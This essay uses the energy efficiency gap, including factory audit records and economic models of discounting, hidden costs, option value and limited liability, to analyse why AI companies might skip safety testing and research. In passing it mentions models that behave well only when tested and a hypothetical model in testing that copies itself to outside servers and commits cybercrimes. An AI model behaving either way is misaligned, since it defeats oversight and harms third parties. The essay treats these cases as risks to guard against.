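# The energy efficiency gap as evidence on why firms skip safety work that pays off later

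## The energy efficiency gap and the question it raises about AI safety

The energy efficiency gap is the difference between the energy-saving investment that would minimise a firm's or household's own costs and the investment it actually makes. Economists have argued since the late 1970s about how wide the gap is, what causes it and whether it exists. Much of the argument is about a question that also applies outside energy: why would an organisation turn down an investment that seems to pay for itself later? Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face the same kind of choice when they decide how much to spend on the safety of their models.

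In a typical example from 1989, the Industrial Assessment Centers (IAC) audited a factory and made seven recommendations. The IAC is a US Department of Energy programme that sends university engineering teams into small and medium-sized factories free of charge. One recommendation was to run the heating, ventilation and air conditioning with a computer program, which the auditors expected to cost $2,000 and save $2,485 a year. The plant did not do this, even though the payback period, meaning the upfront cost divided by the yearly saving, was about ten months.

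The plant's other decisions make the refusal harder to explain. It went ahead with draught-reducing doors at an estimated cost of $47,700, with a payback of more than three years, but turned down a change of temperature settings that the auditors expected to cost nothing and save $12,365 a year. A shortage of cash cannot explain why it refused a free change, and if it had put the quickest paybacks first, it would have chosen the computer program before the doors. Perhaps the workers would have been cold, or the manager did not believe the auditors' estimates. The entry includes no reason, and the programme began to code plants' reasons only in about 1991.

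Refusals like this are common. *Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) analysed 38,920 energy projects that the programme's teams recommended to 9,034 plants between 1981 and 2000. The projects had an average payback period of 1.29 years, but plants adopted 53 per cent of them.

### How the idea developed

The academic literature starts with the economist Jerry Hausman's 1979 study of how households chose air conditioners. An efficient unit cost more to buy and less to run, so each purchase showed how a household weighed money today against money later. Economists say people discount future money when they value it less than the same sum today. A dollar saved ten years from now is worth 61 cents today at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, and 16 cents at 20 per cent.

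Hausman used the purchases to infer an implicit discount rate, the rate that would make the observed choices rational if the projected costs and savings were right. The average was above 20 per cent, according to *Assessing the Energy-Efficiency Gap* (Gerarden, Newell and Stavins, 2015), and many later researchers also found rates far above market interest rates. But the inferred rate depends heavily on the projections being right. A household that expects to use its air conditioner for two weeks a year will seem very impatient to a researcher who assumes it runs all summer.

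In the same year, Daniel Yergin and the Harvard Business School Energy Project made a political version of the argument in their book *Energy Future*. They argued, in a passage reproduced in *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?* (Allcott and Greenstone, 2012), that the United States could use 30 to 40 per cent less energy with no loss in its standard of living. They thought most of the barriers were "institutional, political, and social". Researchers have never quite settled whether the gap exists because people put little weight on the future, as Hausman's households seemed to, or because of obstacles like those Yergin described.

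By 1994 the slow spread of apparently profitable technology had become a recognised puzzle, and the economists Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins gave it a conceptual framework. They distinguished several notions of the gap, because investment can only be too low relative to some right amount. That could be the amount that is best for the buyer, or the amount that is best for society once pollution is counted, which is usually larger. Writers still use the terms differently. Gerarden and his co-authors call the private shortfall the "energy paradox" and keep "gap" for the social one. Allcott and Greenstone use "gap" for the private shortfall, which is the sense that matters for a question about firms' own decisions.

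The optimistic reading still had supporters in 2009, when the consultancy McKinsey & Company estimated that $520 billion of upfront investment in the United States would yield energy savings worth more than $1.2 trillion. Allcott and Greenstone compared such claims to a floor littered with $20 bills that nobody picks up, and concluded that the true gap is much smaller than engineering studies of this kind suggest.

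### Three families of explanation

The standard survey is Gerarden, Newell and Stavins (2017), the version of the 2015 paper published under the same title in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. It sorts the proposed explanations for the gap into market failures, behavioural explanations, and model and measurement errors.

A market failure is a fault in prices, contracts or information that stops people from making a worthwhile investment even when they are thinking clearly. One kind is the split incentive, where one party pays for a measure and another gets the benefit. A landlord who buys the boiler while the tenant pays for the gas has little reason to buy an efficient one. *Bridging the Energy Efficiency Gap* (Gillingham and Palmer, 2013) notes that this can also happen inside a firm, when one person is responsible for the energy bills and another for the capital budget, but adds that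 nobody had measured how much difference this makes.

An information failure is an investment missed because a party does not know what a measure is worth or cannot prove it to others. A builder may know that a house has excellent insulation, but buyers cannot see inside the walls and will not pay extra on the builder's word, so the builder puts less insulation in the next house. Similarly, a firm may struggle to borrow for an energy project because it cannot show lenders that the savings are real.

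An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. Gerarden and colleagues cite estimates that coal-fired electricity causes about 3 to 4 cents of damage per kilowatt-hour, excluding carbon dioxide. To the extent that the factory's electricity bill leaves out this damage, the factory uses more power than is good for everyone else, but it is not making a mistake about its own money. Allcott and Greenstone therefore distinguish externalities from what they call investment inefficiencies, meaning anything that makes a decision-maker give a future saving less weight than its present value. Only an investment inefficiency can produce a gap in the private sense.

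In behavioural explanations, the decision itself is faulty because people overlook running costs, prefer money now, or rely on rules of thumb. In one survey that Gerarden and his co-authors discuss, almost half of vehicle buyers said they had not considered fuel costs. Whether inattention is an error depends on how much time and effort attention takes. The audit programme, now called ITAC, has a record of its team's 2001 visit to an Iowa chemicals plant. The plant's totals for completed work exactly match two steam repairs, so they cannot include a $10,000 heat-recovery project that would have saved $23,473 a year. The project would have paid for itself in about five months, but the annual saving was only about a twentieth of one per cent of the plant's $49 million gas bill, so the manager may have had more important things to attend to.

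In the third family of explanations, the error is the analyst's rather than the firm's. Engineers may have overestimated the savings, or used an average that does not fit the particular buyer. They may also have ignored the value of waiting, since a firm that waits a year learns where energy prices are going and may be able to buy better equipment. Most important here are hidden costs, which are real costs missing from the project estimate, such as staff time, disruption or delay. The trade magazine Compressed Air Best Practices describes a client whose plant had repaired none of the 170 air leaks found in a survey. The client blamed scheduling, overworked staff and an overspent budget, then admitted to having no good answer when asked whether the repairs would cost more than they were worth. Refusals like this one often belong to more than one family. The client's first reasons describe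 hidden costs, while the admission shows an information failure, since the plant did not know the value of the repairs it was putting off.

If market failures or behaviour explain the refusals, firms are passing up savings. But if measurement errors explain all of them, there is no gap, and the plant manager in 1989 may have known more about the building than the visiting students did.

### Safety work at an AI company

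Safety work with deferred payoff means evaluations, controls and safety research that require money or time now and whose benefit, if any, comes from preventing harm later. The wait can be short or very long, as three examples show.

A misuse filter is a control, meaning a safeguard on a model or its use. It screens users' requests or the model's output and blocks dangerous material such as working malware. The company pays for extra computing and loses some goodwill when the filter blocks harmless requests. The benefit can begin the day the filter goes live.

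A pre-release danger test is a kind of evaluation, which measures what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a company might have specialists spend several weeks finding out whether a new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. The company pays the testers and delays the launch, and it gains only reassurance if the model turns out to be unable to help. If the model could help and the company acts on the result, the benefit is the break-ins prevented over the following months.

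Long-term safety research includes work on detecting models that behave well only when someone is testing them. The benefits of this research may come years later, in models nobody has built yet, and some may go to competitors who read the published results. As with other research, much of it will lead nowhere.

The factory's saving would have been easier to see than the harm that AI safety work prevents, because it would have appeared on the next utility bill. A company can count the requests its filter blocked, but it cannot tell from the filter's log how many of them would have led to damage.

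Do the reasons that factories skip profitable energy projects help explain why an AI company would skip safety work? The energy explanations at least make different predictions about the three examples. If companies discount the future heavily, they should fund filters most readily and long-term research least. Hidden costs would discourage the pre-release test most, because delaying a launch by a few weeks could cost far more than the testers' fees. An information failure would discourage any work whose quality outsiders cannot judge, because a company could not charge more for doing it well.

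All of this is inference from energy efficiency to AI safety. The energy studies measured boilers, lamps, cars and refrigerators, and there seems to be no literature yet comparing the two fields. Most work on AI safety spending has not started from the energy efficiency gap. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers who each split their spending between safety and performance. In the model, safety spending sets the probability of a disaster, and performance spending sets how well a developer does against its rivals. Competition can lead a developer to underspend on safety even if it makes no error of judgement.

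*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, is more closely related. It examines a common picture in which a developer will sacrifice only so much usefulness for safety and picks the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. The post warns that developers do not necessarily choose this way. Energy audits give firms a list of measures with prices, so they offer a rare look at whether firms pick the ones that save the most for their cost. By its auditors' figures, the 1989 plant did not choose that way.

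The treatment of externalities limits this comparison. Much of the harm that safety work prevents would fall on people outside the company. A company that skips a test because others would bear the damage is like the factory that ignores the power station's smoke, and the economics of pollution is a better guide to that case than the energy efficiency gap. The gap is evidence only about the benefits that return to the company, such as a lawsuit it avoids or a customer it keeps.

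### Why the kinds of evidence stay apart

Energy economists have looked for the gap in engineers' calculations, in what people buy, in the reasons managers give and in metered energy use after efficiency work is done, and the results conflict. Anderson and Newell recount that engineers typically projected returns of 50 per cent a year or more on home insulation, while a study of actual household energy use found about 10 per cent. The lower figure makes a homeowner who turned down insulation look fairly sensible rather than foolish.

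Studies of a single market can disagree too. One analysis of car purchases found that buyers would pay only 76 cents today to avoid future petrol costs with a present value of one dollar. Others found that car prices fully reflected fuel costs. Studies that infer a discount rate from purchases also cannot identify the reason for it. Gerarden and colleagues point out that a high rate might reflect short-sightedness, a lack of credit, or a reasonable fear that the contractor will do a poor job.

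Combining these results into one verdict would hide their disagreement, which is the part relevant to AI. A list of rejected projects shows that firms turn down efficiency investments, but showing that they were wrong to do so requires a different kind of evidence. For energy, most of that evidence comes from households, with much less from commerce and industry. The audited plants were mostly small manufacturers with no in-house staff to do the assessment. A leading AI developer employs specialists in the safety work it might be skipping, so ignorance of the options is less likely to explain its choices than those of a factory manager in 1989.

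## A model of why an investment is skipped

The factory that turned down a computer program with a ten-month payback in 1989 may have undervalued the saving or faced costs that the auditors left out. Allcott and Greenstone built a small model with a separate symbol for each possibility. The model has two periods. In the first, a firm or household chooses between an ordinary piece of equipment and an efficient one that costs more. In the second, it uses the equipment and pays for the energy.

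The extra upfront cost is c. The saving is the product of the price of energy, how heavily the owner uses the equipment, and how much less energy the efficient version needs per unit of use. Since the money arrives later, the model divides it by 1 + r, where r is the discount rate adjusted for risk. Call the result S, the present value of the saving. The hidden cost, ξ (the Greek letter xi), covers whatever the project estimate omits. It can be negative, because insulation also makes a house less draughty and no energy bill records that. A firm that weighs all this correctly will invest if

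S − ξ > c

To allow for mistakes, the model multiplies the saving by a weight, γ (gamma):

γS − ξ > c

The two rules are the same when γ = 1. At γ = 0.7, the firm values a dollar of discounted savings at 70 cents, so it will refuse some investments that would have made it money. An energy efficiency gap exists exactly when γ is below 1. The car buyers who would pay only 76 cents to avoid a dollar of future petrol costs had a γ of 0.76. γ can also be above 1, for instance if a buyer overestimates the saving.

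Allcott and Greenstone use the single parameter γ to cover ignorance, inattention, lack of credit and the difficulty of proving a saving to a buyer or tenant, so a low γ need not mean that the firm is short-sighted. Knowing γ is enough to predict how many more people will buy efficient equipment after a subsidy, but explaining why they were not buying it requires other evidence.

The last symbol, φ (phi), is for harm to others. Allcott and Greenstone define it as the damage per unit of energy that the price leaves out. It is simpler here to let φ stand for the present value of all the outside harm that an investment avoids. Society would want the investment if

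S + φ − ξ > c

Here γ is 1 again, because society has no reason to undervalue the saving. But the hidden cost remains, because staff time and disruption use up real resources.

### The symbols in an AI company

For safety work, c is the cost of testers and computing. S is the loss the company itself can expect to avoid, which is the reduction in the chance of an accident times what the accident would cost the company in lawsuits, fines, lost customers or a withdrawn product. As with an air conditioner, the value depends on use. A test costs about the same for a model with ten thousand users as for one with a hundred million, but it prevents far fewer accidents in the model with fewer users, so a company could reasonably skip it there.

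For safety work, the hidden cost ξ is staff time and, above all, launch delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The company probably knows about this cost, but it is hidden from critics, who can find out what testers charge much more easily than how three weeks of delay would affect sales.

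Harm to others, φ, covers all losses that the company does not end up paying for. In one example from the report, someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, and the victim bears the psychological and social harm. According to the report, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. These are separate problems in the model. Delay shrinks S through ordinary discounting, even if the company makes no mistake. When a harm is hard to trace, S shrinks because nobody can sue, and the loss becomes part of φ.

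Some harm to customers lowers the price a company can charge. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. In the basic model, the supplier faces no legal liability or reputational damage. It still gains from safety, because the agencies will pay more for a safer language model. But it does not receive the full value of the improvement, so it may invest too little even though everyone in the model maximises profit correctly (γ is 1). The model covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

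The weight γ covers whatever makes the company undervalue its own future losses, such as an overconfident founder or a manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch. It is harder to identify for safety work than for energy efficiency, because nobody sees the accidents that a test prevents. If the true reduction in risk is 2 percentage points but the company believes it is 1.4, the company will behave like one that knows the true figure and has a γ of 0.7. In practice, whether the company is making an error depends on whether it or the outside analyst has the better estimate, and for rare accidents there may be no data to settle that.

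### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A company can run a pre-release test for $2 million. The test and the resulting fixes would cut the chance of an accident one year later by 2 percentage points. The accident would cost the company $500 million, so the expected saving is $10 million, which is worth about $9.1 million today at a discount rate of 10 per cent.

If delay and staff time cost another $5 million, a company with γ = 1 runs the test, because $9.1 million less $5 million leaves $4.1 million, more than the $2 million fee. A company with γ = 0.7 counts the saving as only $6.4 million, which leaves $1.4 million, so it skips the test. If delay and staff time cost $8 million, even a company with γ = 1 skips the test, because it is left with only $1.1 million.

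If the same accident also does $2 billion of harm to other people, avoiding a 2 per cent chance of that harm is worth another $36.4 million today. The benefit to everyone is then $45.5 million, so the test is worthwhile for society in every case. The table also includes a company for which $200 million of the loss falls on other people instead, perhaps because the victims cannot prove who harmed them. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

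| Company | Value of S | γ | ξ | Left to set against the $2m fee | Company's decision | Left when harm to others counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs its own loss correctly | 9.1 | 1 | 5 | 4.1 | Test | 40.5 |
| Underweights its own loss | 9.1 | 0.7 | 5 | 1.4 | Skip | 40.5 |
| Faces a costly delay | 9.1 | 1 | 8 | 1.1 | Skip | 37.5 |
| Passes more of the loss to others | 5.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | Skip | 40.5 |

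An investment inefficiency, a hidden cost or an externality could each explain the same skipped test, and the three look alike from outside. A critic who knew only that the company had refused to pay $2 million to save an expected $10 million next year would infer an implicit discount rate above 400 per cent. But the company that underweights its loss uses a rate of about 57 per cent, and the company with the costly delay uses 10 per cent, like everyone else.

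To estimate γ, a researcher has to know everything else that the firm cares about, because a refusal to invest does not by itself show whether the firm had a good reason or made a mistake. Allcott and Greenstone describe analysts who explain away the energy gap by assuming that people know what they are doing, so if they do not buy efficient equipment, its unobserved costs must be large. That reasoning could be used to justify any refusal, but it is no better to treat every refusal as a mistake.

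Economists can estimate γ because it multiplies the saving but not the costs. Studies of cars and appliances compare how buyers respond to an extra dollar of purchase price and to an extra dollar of discounted running costs. The response to running costs divided by the response to price is γ, as long as the researcher has made the right assumptions about usage, discount rates and the energy prices buyers expect.

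The same method would distinguish two of the invented companies, the underweighting one and the one with the costly delay. If the testers cut their fee by $0.7 million, only the underweighting company would start testing. A larger penalty for accidents would not distinguish them, because both would start testing once the present value of the loss avoided rose by a little over $0.9 million. Doing this with real AI companies would require many similar decisions and good figures for the cost of delay, which companies have little reason to publish.

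### When most of the benefit goes to others

The main difficulty with using energy as evidence is the relative size of S and φ. The energy gap concerns only S, which is large in energy. Allcott and Greenstone use an average US electricity price of 9.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, while Gerarden and colleagues cite 3 to 4 cents of damage from coal power, excluding damage from carbon dioxide. Somebody who saves a unit of that electricity keeps well over half of the combined benefit. The company in the invented example keeps a fifth, and for a real catastrophe the share might be far smaller.

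The share varies widely between kinds of safety work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. A chatbot that invents a refund policy annoys the business paying for it, and the developer that fixes the problem wins customers, so competition should lead developers to do much of that work. Trout's example of the second kind is a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes. Its victims may never have bought anything from the developer. Trout also argues that reducing rare and uncertain risks gives a company no reliable competitive advantage, and that safety research tends to spill over to competitors. In this section's model, φ includes competitors' gains from published research as well as the harm avoided.

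An externality also affects how much people use a product after buying it. Allcott and Greenstone explain that when petrol is too cheap, people buy too many gas guzzlers and then drive them too much, whereas many investment inefficiencies affect only the purchase. A car owner who overlooked fuel costs when buying still has to pay them when driving. An AI company has no such reminder when it decides how widely to release a model, because the accident is still in the future. A company with a low γ may therefore test too little and also release too widely.

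A firm that maximises its profits perfectly (γ = 1) still leaves φ, the benefit to other people, out of its calculation, so economists would expect it to spend too little on their safety. They would expect this even if every study of boilers and cars had found no energy efficiency gap. Firms that miss savings on their own bills will often miss benefits to strangers too, but the energy evidence isn't needed to reach that conclusion.

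A private gap would add some doubt about the remedy. If the law makes a company pay for harm to others, that harm becomes one of its own future losses, and a company with a low γ will underweight it too. In the invented example, this underweighting hardly matters. If the company must pay the entire $2.5 billion, and is able to, the test is worth $45.5 million to it, and with a hidden cost of $5 million it would skip the test only if γ fell below about 0.15. A γ of 0.7 changes the decision when the costs and benefits are close, as they were when the company counted only its own loss.

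The word "surely" is also too strong. A firm that misses a small gain gives only weak evidence that it would miss a large one, because careful decisions cost money. Jones, Bjornstad and Greer (2002), in *Making Energy-Efficiency and Productivity Investments in Commercial Buildings*, point out that a business may do best to give small decisions outside its main line of work only a cursory look, or to ignore them. The Iowa plant's heat-recovery project was that kind of decision, since it was tiny compared with the plant's gas bill. A possible $500 million loss would probably reach the board. But Trout lists overconfidence among the problems of a young industry full of start-ups, and people may underweight a disaster they have never seen even more than they underweight a familiar bill. So γ could be higher or lower for AI accidents than for boilers. A company may also care about harm to strangers.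 If its founders care about catastrophes, it may count part of φ as its own loss, and it could then neglect its electricity bill and still fund public safety.

The argument weakens further if the private gap is small, as Allcott and Greenstone concluded. In that case, most of the energy projects that firms turned down had high hidden costs or overstated savings. Firms would already be taking most of the profitable projects, so there would be no reason to assume that they generally fail to look ahead. The corresponding guess about AI is that companies skip tests because delay is expensive or because the harm falls on someone else.

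### The value of waiting

The model so far gives the firm only one chance to invest, which Jones and colleagues call the "now-or-never" assumption. Most firms can wait, and waiting can be worth more than investing now, even when investing now would be profitable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI company could spend $10 million on a monitoring system designed for its current type of AI model. The system would be worth $24 million if the company keeps that type and nothing if it switches to another, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

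Investing today has an expected profit of $2 million, which is half of $24 million minus the $10 million cost. If the company waits a year, it will learn whether the system will be useful, and it will pay the $10 million only if it will be. Waiting loses a year of protection, so a useful system would then be worth $20 million, for a profit of $10 million. The chance of that profit is one half, so the expected profit from waiting is $5 million, or about $4.5 million when discounted by a year at 10 per cent. The company should wait, even though γ is 1, ξ is zero and investing today would be profitable on average.

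Waiting is the better choice here because the company avoids the bad outcome and still gets most of the benefit of the good one. Jones and colleagues describe a "bad news principle", under which investors judge a project by its worst possible outcome instead of its expected value. They invest if the worst case is still profitable, and otherwise wait to see whether prospects improve. If the uncertainty never goes away, they may wait indefinitely.

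Hassett and Metcalf (1992), in *Energy Tax Credits and Residential Conservation Investment*, calculated the size of this effect for home improvements such as insulation, which have almost no resale value. They assumed that the price of energy, relative to the cost of the equipment, follows a trend with random percentage changes around it. Under that assumption, a household does best to wait until the savings are b/(b − 1) times the usual break-even level, where b depends on the discount rate, the trend and the size of the random changes. Using US prices from 1955 to 1981 and a real discount rate of 5 per cent, they found that b was 1.31, so the factor was 4.23.

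They then simulated households whose potential savings averaged 20 per cent of their energy costs. With no uncertainty, 40 per cent invested within five years and 99 per cent within twenty. In a run with uncertain prices, fewer than 5 per cent had invested after twenty years. Investment was also low across 500 repetitions. On average, 7.5 per cent had invested after ten years, and the highest figure was 31 per cent.

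Metcalf and Hassett (1993), in *Energy Conservation Investment*, expressed the result as a hurdle rate about four times the standard one. They argued that the high discount rates attributed to investors may be neither irrational nor caused by a market failure. Allcott and Greenstone say that their model leaves out irreversibility and uncertainty. An analyst who applied that model to Metcalf and Hassett's households, with no hidden cost, would estimate a γ of about 0.24, even though the households were making no mistake.

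However, the factor is sensitive to the start date of the price data. It rose from 4.23 to 7.65 when Hassett and Metcalf started their data in 1960 instead of 1955. Gillingham and Palmer report two objections to the model. Sanstad, Blumstein and Stoft argued in 1995 that the value of waiting may be too small to explain the implicit discount rates seen in many settings. Baker showed in 2012 that the result does not apply when the buyer chooses among several products of different efficiency. Waiting is also not always practical, since a household whose only boiler has broken cannot wait years for gas prices to settle. In *Can Irreversibility Explain the Slow Diffusion of Energy Saving Technologies?* (1996), Metcalf and Hassett replied to their critics that the model can produce hurdle rates as high as those in the literature.

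Even if that is right for home insulation, it does not explain why firms skip the factory projects that pay back fastest. If the auditors' figures were correct, the 1989 computer program would have returned about 124 per cent of its cost each year. That is well above a required return of 40 per cent, which is four times an ordinary discount rate of 10 per cent.

For AI, the value of waiting depends on which decision is hard to reverse. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, distinguishes waiting from running a pilot. A firm that waits keeps its money but learns nothing about how the technology would work for it. A firm that runs a pilot spends a limited amount to find out, and can still abandon the project. For an AI company, a pre-release test is like the pilot, and the release is the commitment. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make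 up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies. So the uncertainty that gives a homeowner a reason to put off insulation gives an AI company a reason to test now and put off the release. The company also cannot leave a pre-release test until after the launch.

A company gains little by waiting to add a filter, which is easier to reverse because the company can switch it off if it blocks too much. Waiting is easier to justify for long-term research, because a method for inspecting today's models may not work on the next kind. But research takes years, so a company that waits until the danger is clear may not have results until after it has released the dangerous model. The sooner such a model might be released, the less the option to wait is worth.

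### A company that cannot pay for the harm

In principle, the law can move harm from φ into S by making the company pay damages, but only up to the amount the company is able to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility worth $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

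Courts might instead hold the invented company with the $8 million hidden cost liable for all $2.5 billion of harm. If it could pay, avoiding a 2 per cent chance of that loss would be worth $45.5 million to it, and it would run the test. But if everything it owned were worth $500 million, it could lose no more than that, so the test would again be worth $9.1 million to it and the company would skip it. The break-even point is $550 million of assets. With less than that, the company would skip the test whether a court would award $1 billion or $100 billion.

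The legal rule can move the break-even point. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. Suppose that the test cuts the chance of the accident from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, and that courts regard running it as due care. Under strict liability, a company that tests still has a 3 per cent chance of paying. Under negligence, it escapes liability completely, so the test removes the full 5 per cent chance of paying, and a company with only $220 million of assets would find it worthwhile. Shavell proves that, in general, injurers start to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability, although those with low enough assets still act negligently.

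However, Trout cites the economist Randolph Beard's point that limited assets also make precautions slightly cheaper, because the money spent on them might otherwise have gone to the victims. The discount is tiny for rare disasters. If the remaining chance of bankruptcy is 3 per cent, the owners' expected saving on a $10 million test is $0.3 million.

Trout considered whether AI developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ability to pay depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Those figures date from mid-2025, and the leading start-ups have grown much larger since, so $20 billion would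 now be easier for them to pay.

Trout had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main distortion, but concluded that other pressures, including the race for market share, matter at least as much. The simple model counts only the money a company has now and ignores the future profits that bankruptcy would take away, which may be most of what the owners of a fast-growing company stand to lose. Counting those profits raises the cap on S but doesn't remove it. Owners who could lose $500 billion have good reason to avoid a $20 billion accident, but they would bear at most a tenth of the harm from a $5 trillion catastrophe.

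## Audit records and surveys of the payback firms demand

To judge whether a firm undervalues future savings, a researcher needs an estimate of those savings. The oldest estimates come from engineers, who list the energy-saving measures possible in a building or factory, price each one and count those that look profitable. According to the encyclopedia article *Conservation Supply Curves*, several people, including Amory Lovins and Arthur Rosenfeld, developed this approach independently in the late 1970s. Alan Meier, Janice Wright and Rosenfeld turned it into a standard procedure a few years later.

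### Engineers' cost curves

The procedure starts with the cost of conserved energy, which is what a firm pays to save one unit. The engineer spreads the purchase price over the life of the equipment, as if repaying a loan, adds any change in yearly maintenance, and divides by the energy saved each year:

cost of conserved energy = [K × d / (1 − (1 + d)^−n) + M] / E

Here K is the purchase price, d the discount rate, n the equipment's life in years, M the change in maintenance and E the energy saved per year. The National Academies' *Conservation Supply Curves for Buildings* calls the fraction that multiplies K the capital recovery rate.

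Suppose a new motor costs $10,000, lasts ten years, needs no extra maintenance and saves 30,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the saved electricity costs 4.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Meier (1982), in *Supply Curves of Conserved Energy*, counts a measure as economical if it costs less than the energy it replaces, so the motor qualifies when electricity sells for 9.1 cents. At a discount rate of 80 per cent, the saved electricity costs 26.7 cents and the motor does not qualify. An engineer draws the supply curve by ranking all the measures from cheapest to most expensive, and those that cost less than the price of energy make up the profitable potential.

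McKinsey's *Unlocking Energy Efficiency in the U.S. Economy* (2009) put the profitable savings at about 23 per cent of projected US energy demand in 2020, excluding transport. It examined 675 existing technologies and discounted the savings at 7 per cent. It left out the cost of programmes to persuade people to adopt the technologies, and did not estimate how much of the potential was achievable. So the 23 per cent is roughly how much energy buyers would choose to save if they could borrow at 7 per cent, had no hidden costs and got the savings the engineers predicted.

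### Differences between firms in one industry

Other researchers look for missed savings by comparing firms with one another. In *The great dispersion in energy productivity between firms*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), De Lyon and Dechezleprêtre (2025) used data from nine countries to compare firms' energy productivity, the value a firm adds per unit of energy. Within the same narrow industry, the firm at the 90th percentile was on average 20 times as productive as the firm at the 10th. For labour productivity, the ratio was five. The OECD's *How improving industrial energy productivity can cut emissions and boost competitiveness* estimates that total energy use would fall by 42 per cent for the same output if the worst quarter of firms caught up with the firm at the 25th percentile of their industry.

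The worst quarter are not necessarily wasting energy, because firms in one industry may make different things. The French category for basic iron and steel alone contains 123 products, from remelted scrap ingots to stainless steel slabs. Slides on an earlier draft, *The Great Dispersion in Energy Productivity Across Firms* (2025), put the French ratio at 12.2 within narrow industries but 8.5 among single-product firms that made the same product. Product mix therefore explains part of the spread, but a good deal remains.

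Some of the rest may be sensible too. Steelmakers use either blast furnaces or electric arc furnaces, and a company with a working blast furnace might lose money by scrapping it. In France in 2019, the smallest users paid about 18 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity and the largest paid less than 6, so a motor that pays for itself in a small workshop may not do so in a large mill. Energy also averaged only about 5 per cent of total costs, against 31 per cent for labour, and De Lyon and Dechezleprêtre found almost no relationship between a firm's profits and its energy productivity.

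Competition reduces some of the energy waste that managers fail to address. *The Survival of the Energy-Fittest* (Jo and Houde, 2026) found that energy intensity in French manufacturing fell more because of which firms survived and gained market share than because individual firms improved. Competition has this effect only if wasteful firms pay for the energy they waste. An AI company that neglected safety would face no such pressure if the harm fell on other people.

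### What the audited plants did

The US audit programme has better evidence on decisions because its files record what the plant did about each recommendation. To qualify, a plant had to have fewer than 500 employees, annual sales below $100 million and an energy bill of between $100,000 and $2 million. The auditors telephoned six to nine months after their report to ask which projects had gone ahead. A project counted as adopted if the plant had done it or said it definitely would within a year of the call.

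The average project in Anderson and Newell's sample would have cost $7,400 and saved about $5,600 a year. Plants adopted 53 per cent of the projects, which cost about $103 million in total and saved an estimated $100 million a year. The rejected projects would have cost $186 million and saved $117 million a year. Plants therefore tended to pick the better projects, but the ones they rejected still had a projected return of 63 per cent a year.

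Payback was a fairly weak predictor of whether a plant would adopt a project. Anderson and Newell compared projects within the same plant, so that a generally thrifty or careless manager could not distort the result. A 10 per cent longer payback made a plant only about 0.8 percentage points less likely to adopt a project. Plants adopted only about 70 per cent of projects with a payback close to zero, and still adopted about 30 per cent of those that took nine years. They also adopted 60 per cent of motor projects but only 44 per cent of heating, steam and cooling projects, although the two types had almost the same average payback. Something the auditors did not price, perhaps disruption or technical risk, must account for much of that difference.

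Plants also responded more to cost than to savings. A 10 per cent higher project cost lowered the chance of adoption by a little over 0.8 percentage points, while a 10 per cent higher yearly saving raised it by only 0.6, so cost had about 40 per cent more effect. In two studies from 1995, cost had three times and eight times the effect of savings, but those studies could measure savings only through changes in energy prices. When Anderson and Newell looked at energy prices alone, cost had a little more than twice the effect of prices.

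The 40 per cent compares responses to percentage changes in cost and savings, so it can't be converted into a γ of about 0.7, where γ is the weight on future savings in Allcott and Greenstone's model. A firm that always valued a dollar of savings at 70 cents would demand a higher return, but it would react just as strongly to a 10 per cent rise in savings as to a 10 per cent cut in cost. Something else must explain the stronger response to cost. Managers may concentrate on the purchase price, or trust a supplier's quotation more than a forecast of energy prices. The auditors' savings figures may also be a poor measure of what managers expected.

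Spending limits may also explain why firms pass up energy-saving measures. Woodruff, Roop and colleagues studied the same programme for the US Department of Energy in *Analysis of Energy-Efficiency Investment Decisions by Small and Medium-Size Manufacturers* (1996). They concluded that a measure's initial cost affected plants' decisions somewhat more than its payback did. Plants carried out 65 per cent of the measures that cost up to $5,000 but only 31 per cent of those above $100,000. In a 1994 survey of 104 client companies, 58 per cent regarded anything above $5,000 as a large investment, whatever its payback. Larger sums often had to go through the annual capital budget, while a plant manager could pay for small ones out of maintenance money.

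Plants carried out only 58 per cent of the 5,274 recommendations that the auditors recorded as having no cost, such as changes to schedules or settings. No discount rate gives a firm a reason to refuse a saving that costs nothing. For a few of these measures, the cost may just be missing from the records. When plants did not carry out the others, the measure had a cost that the auditors did not see, the plant did not believe in the saving, or nobody got round to making the change.

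### From a payback threshold to a discount rate

Anderson and Newell also estimated the longest payback each plant would accept, using the 5,263 plants that had adopted some projects and refused others. If a plant applied a strict threshold, every project it adopted would have a shorter payback than every project it refused, and the threshold would lie between the two groups. Most plants were not this consistent, so Anderson and Newell used the midpoint between the shortest payback a plant refused and the longest it adopted. The median threshold was 1.2 years and the mean 1.4, and about 79 per cent of plants had a threshold below two years.

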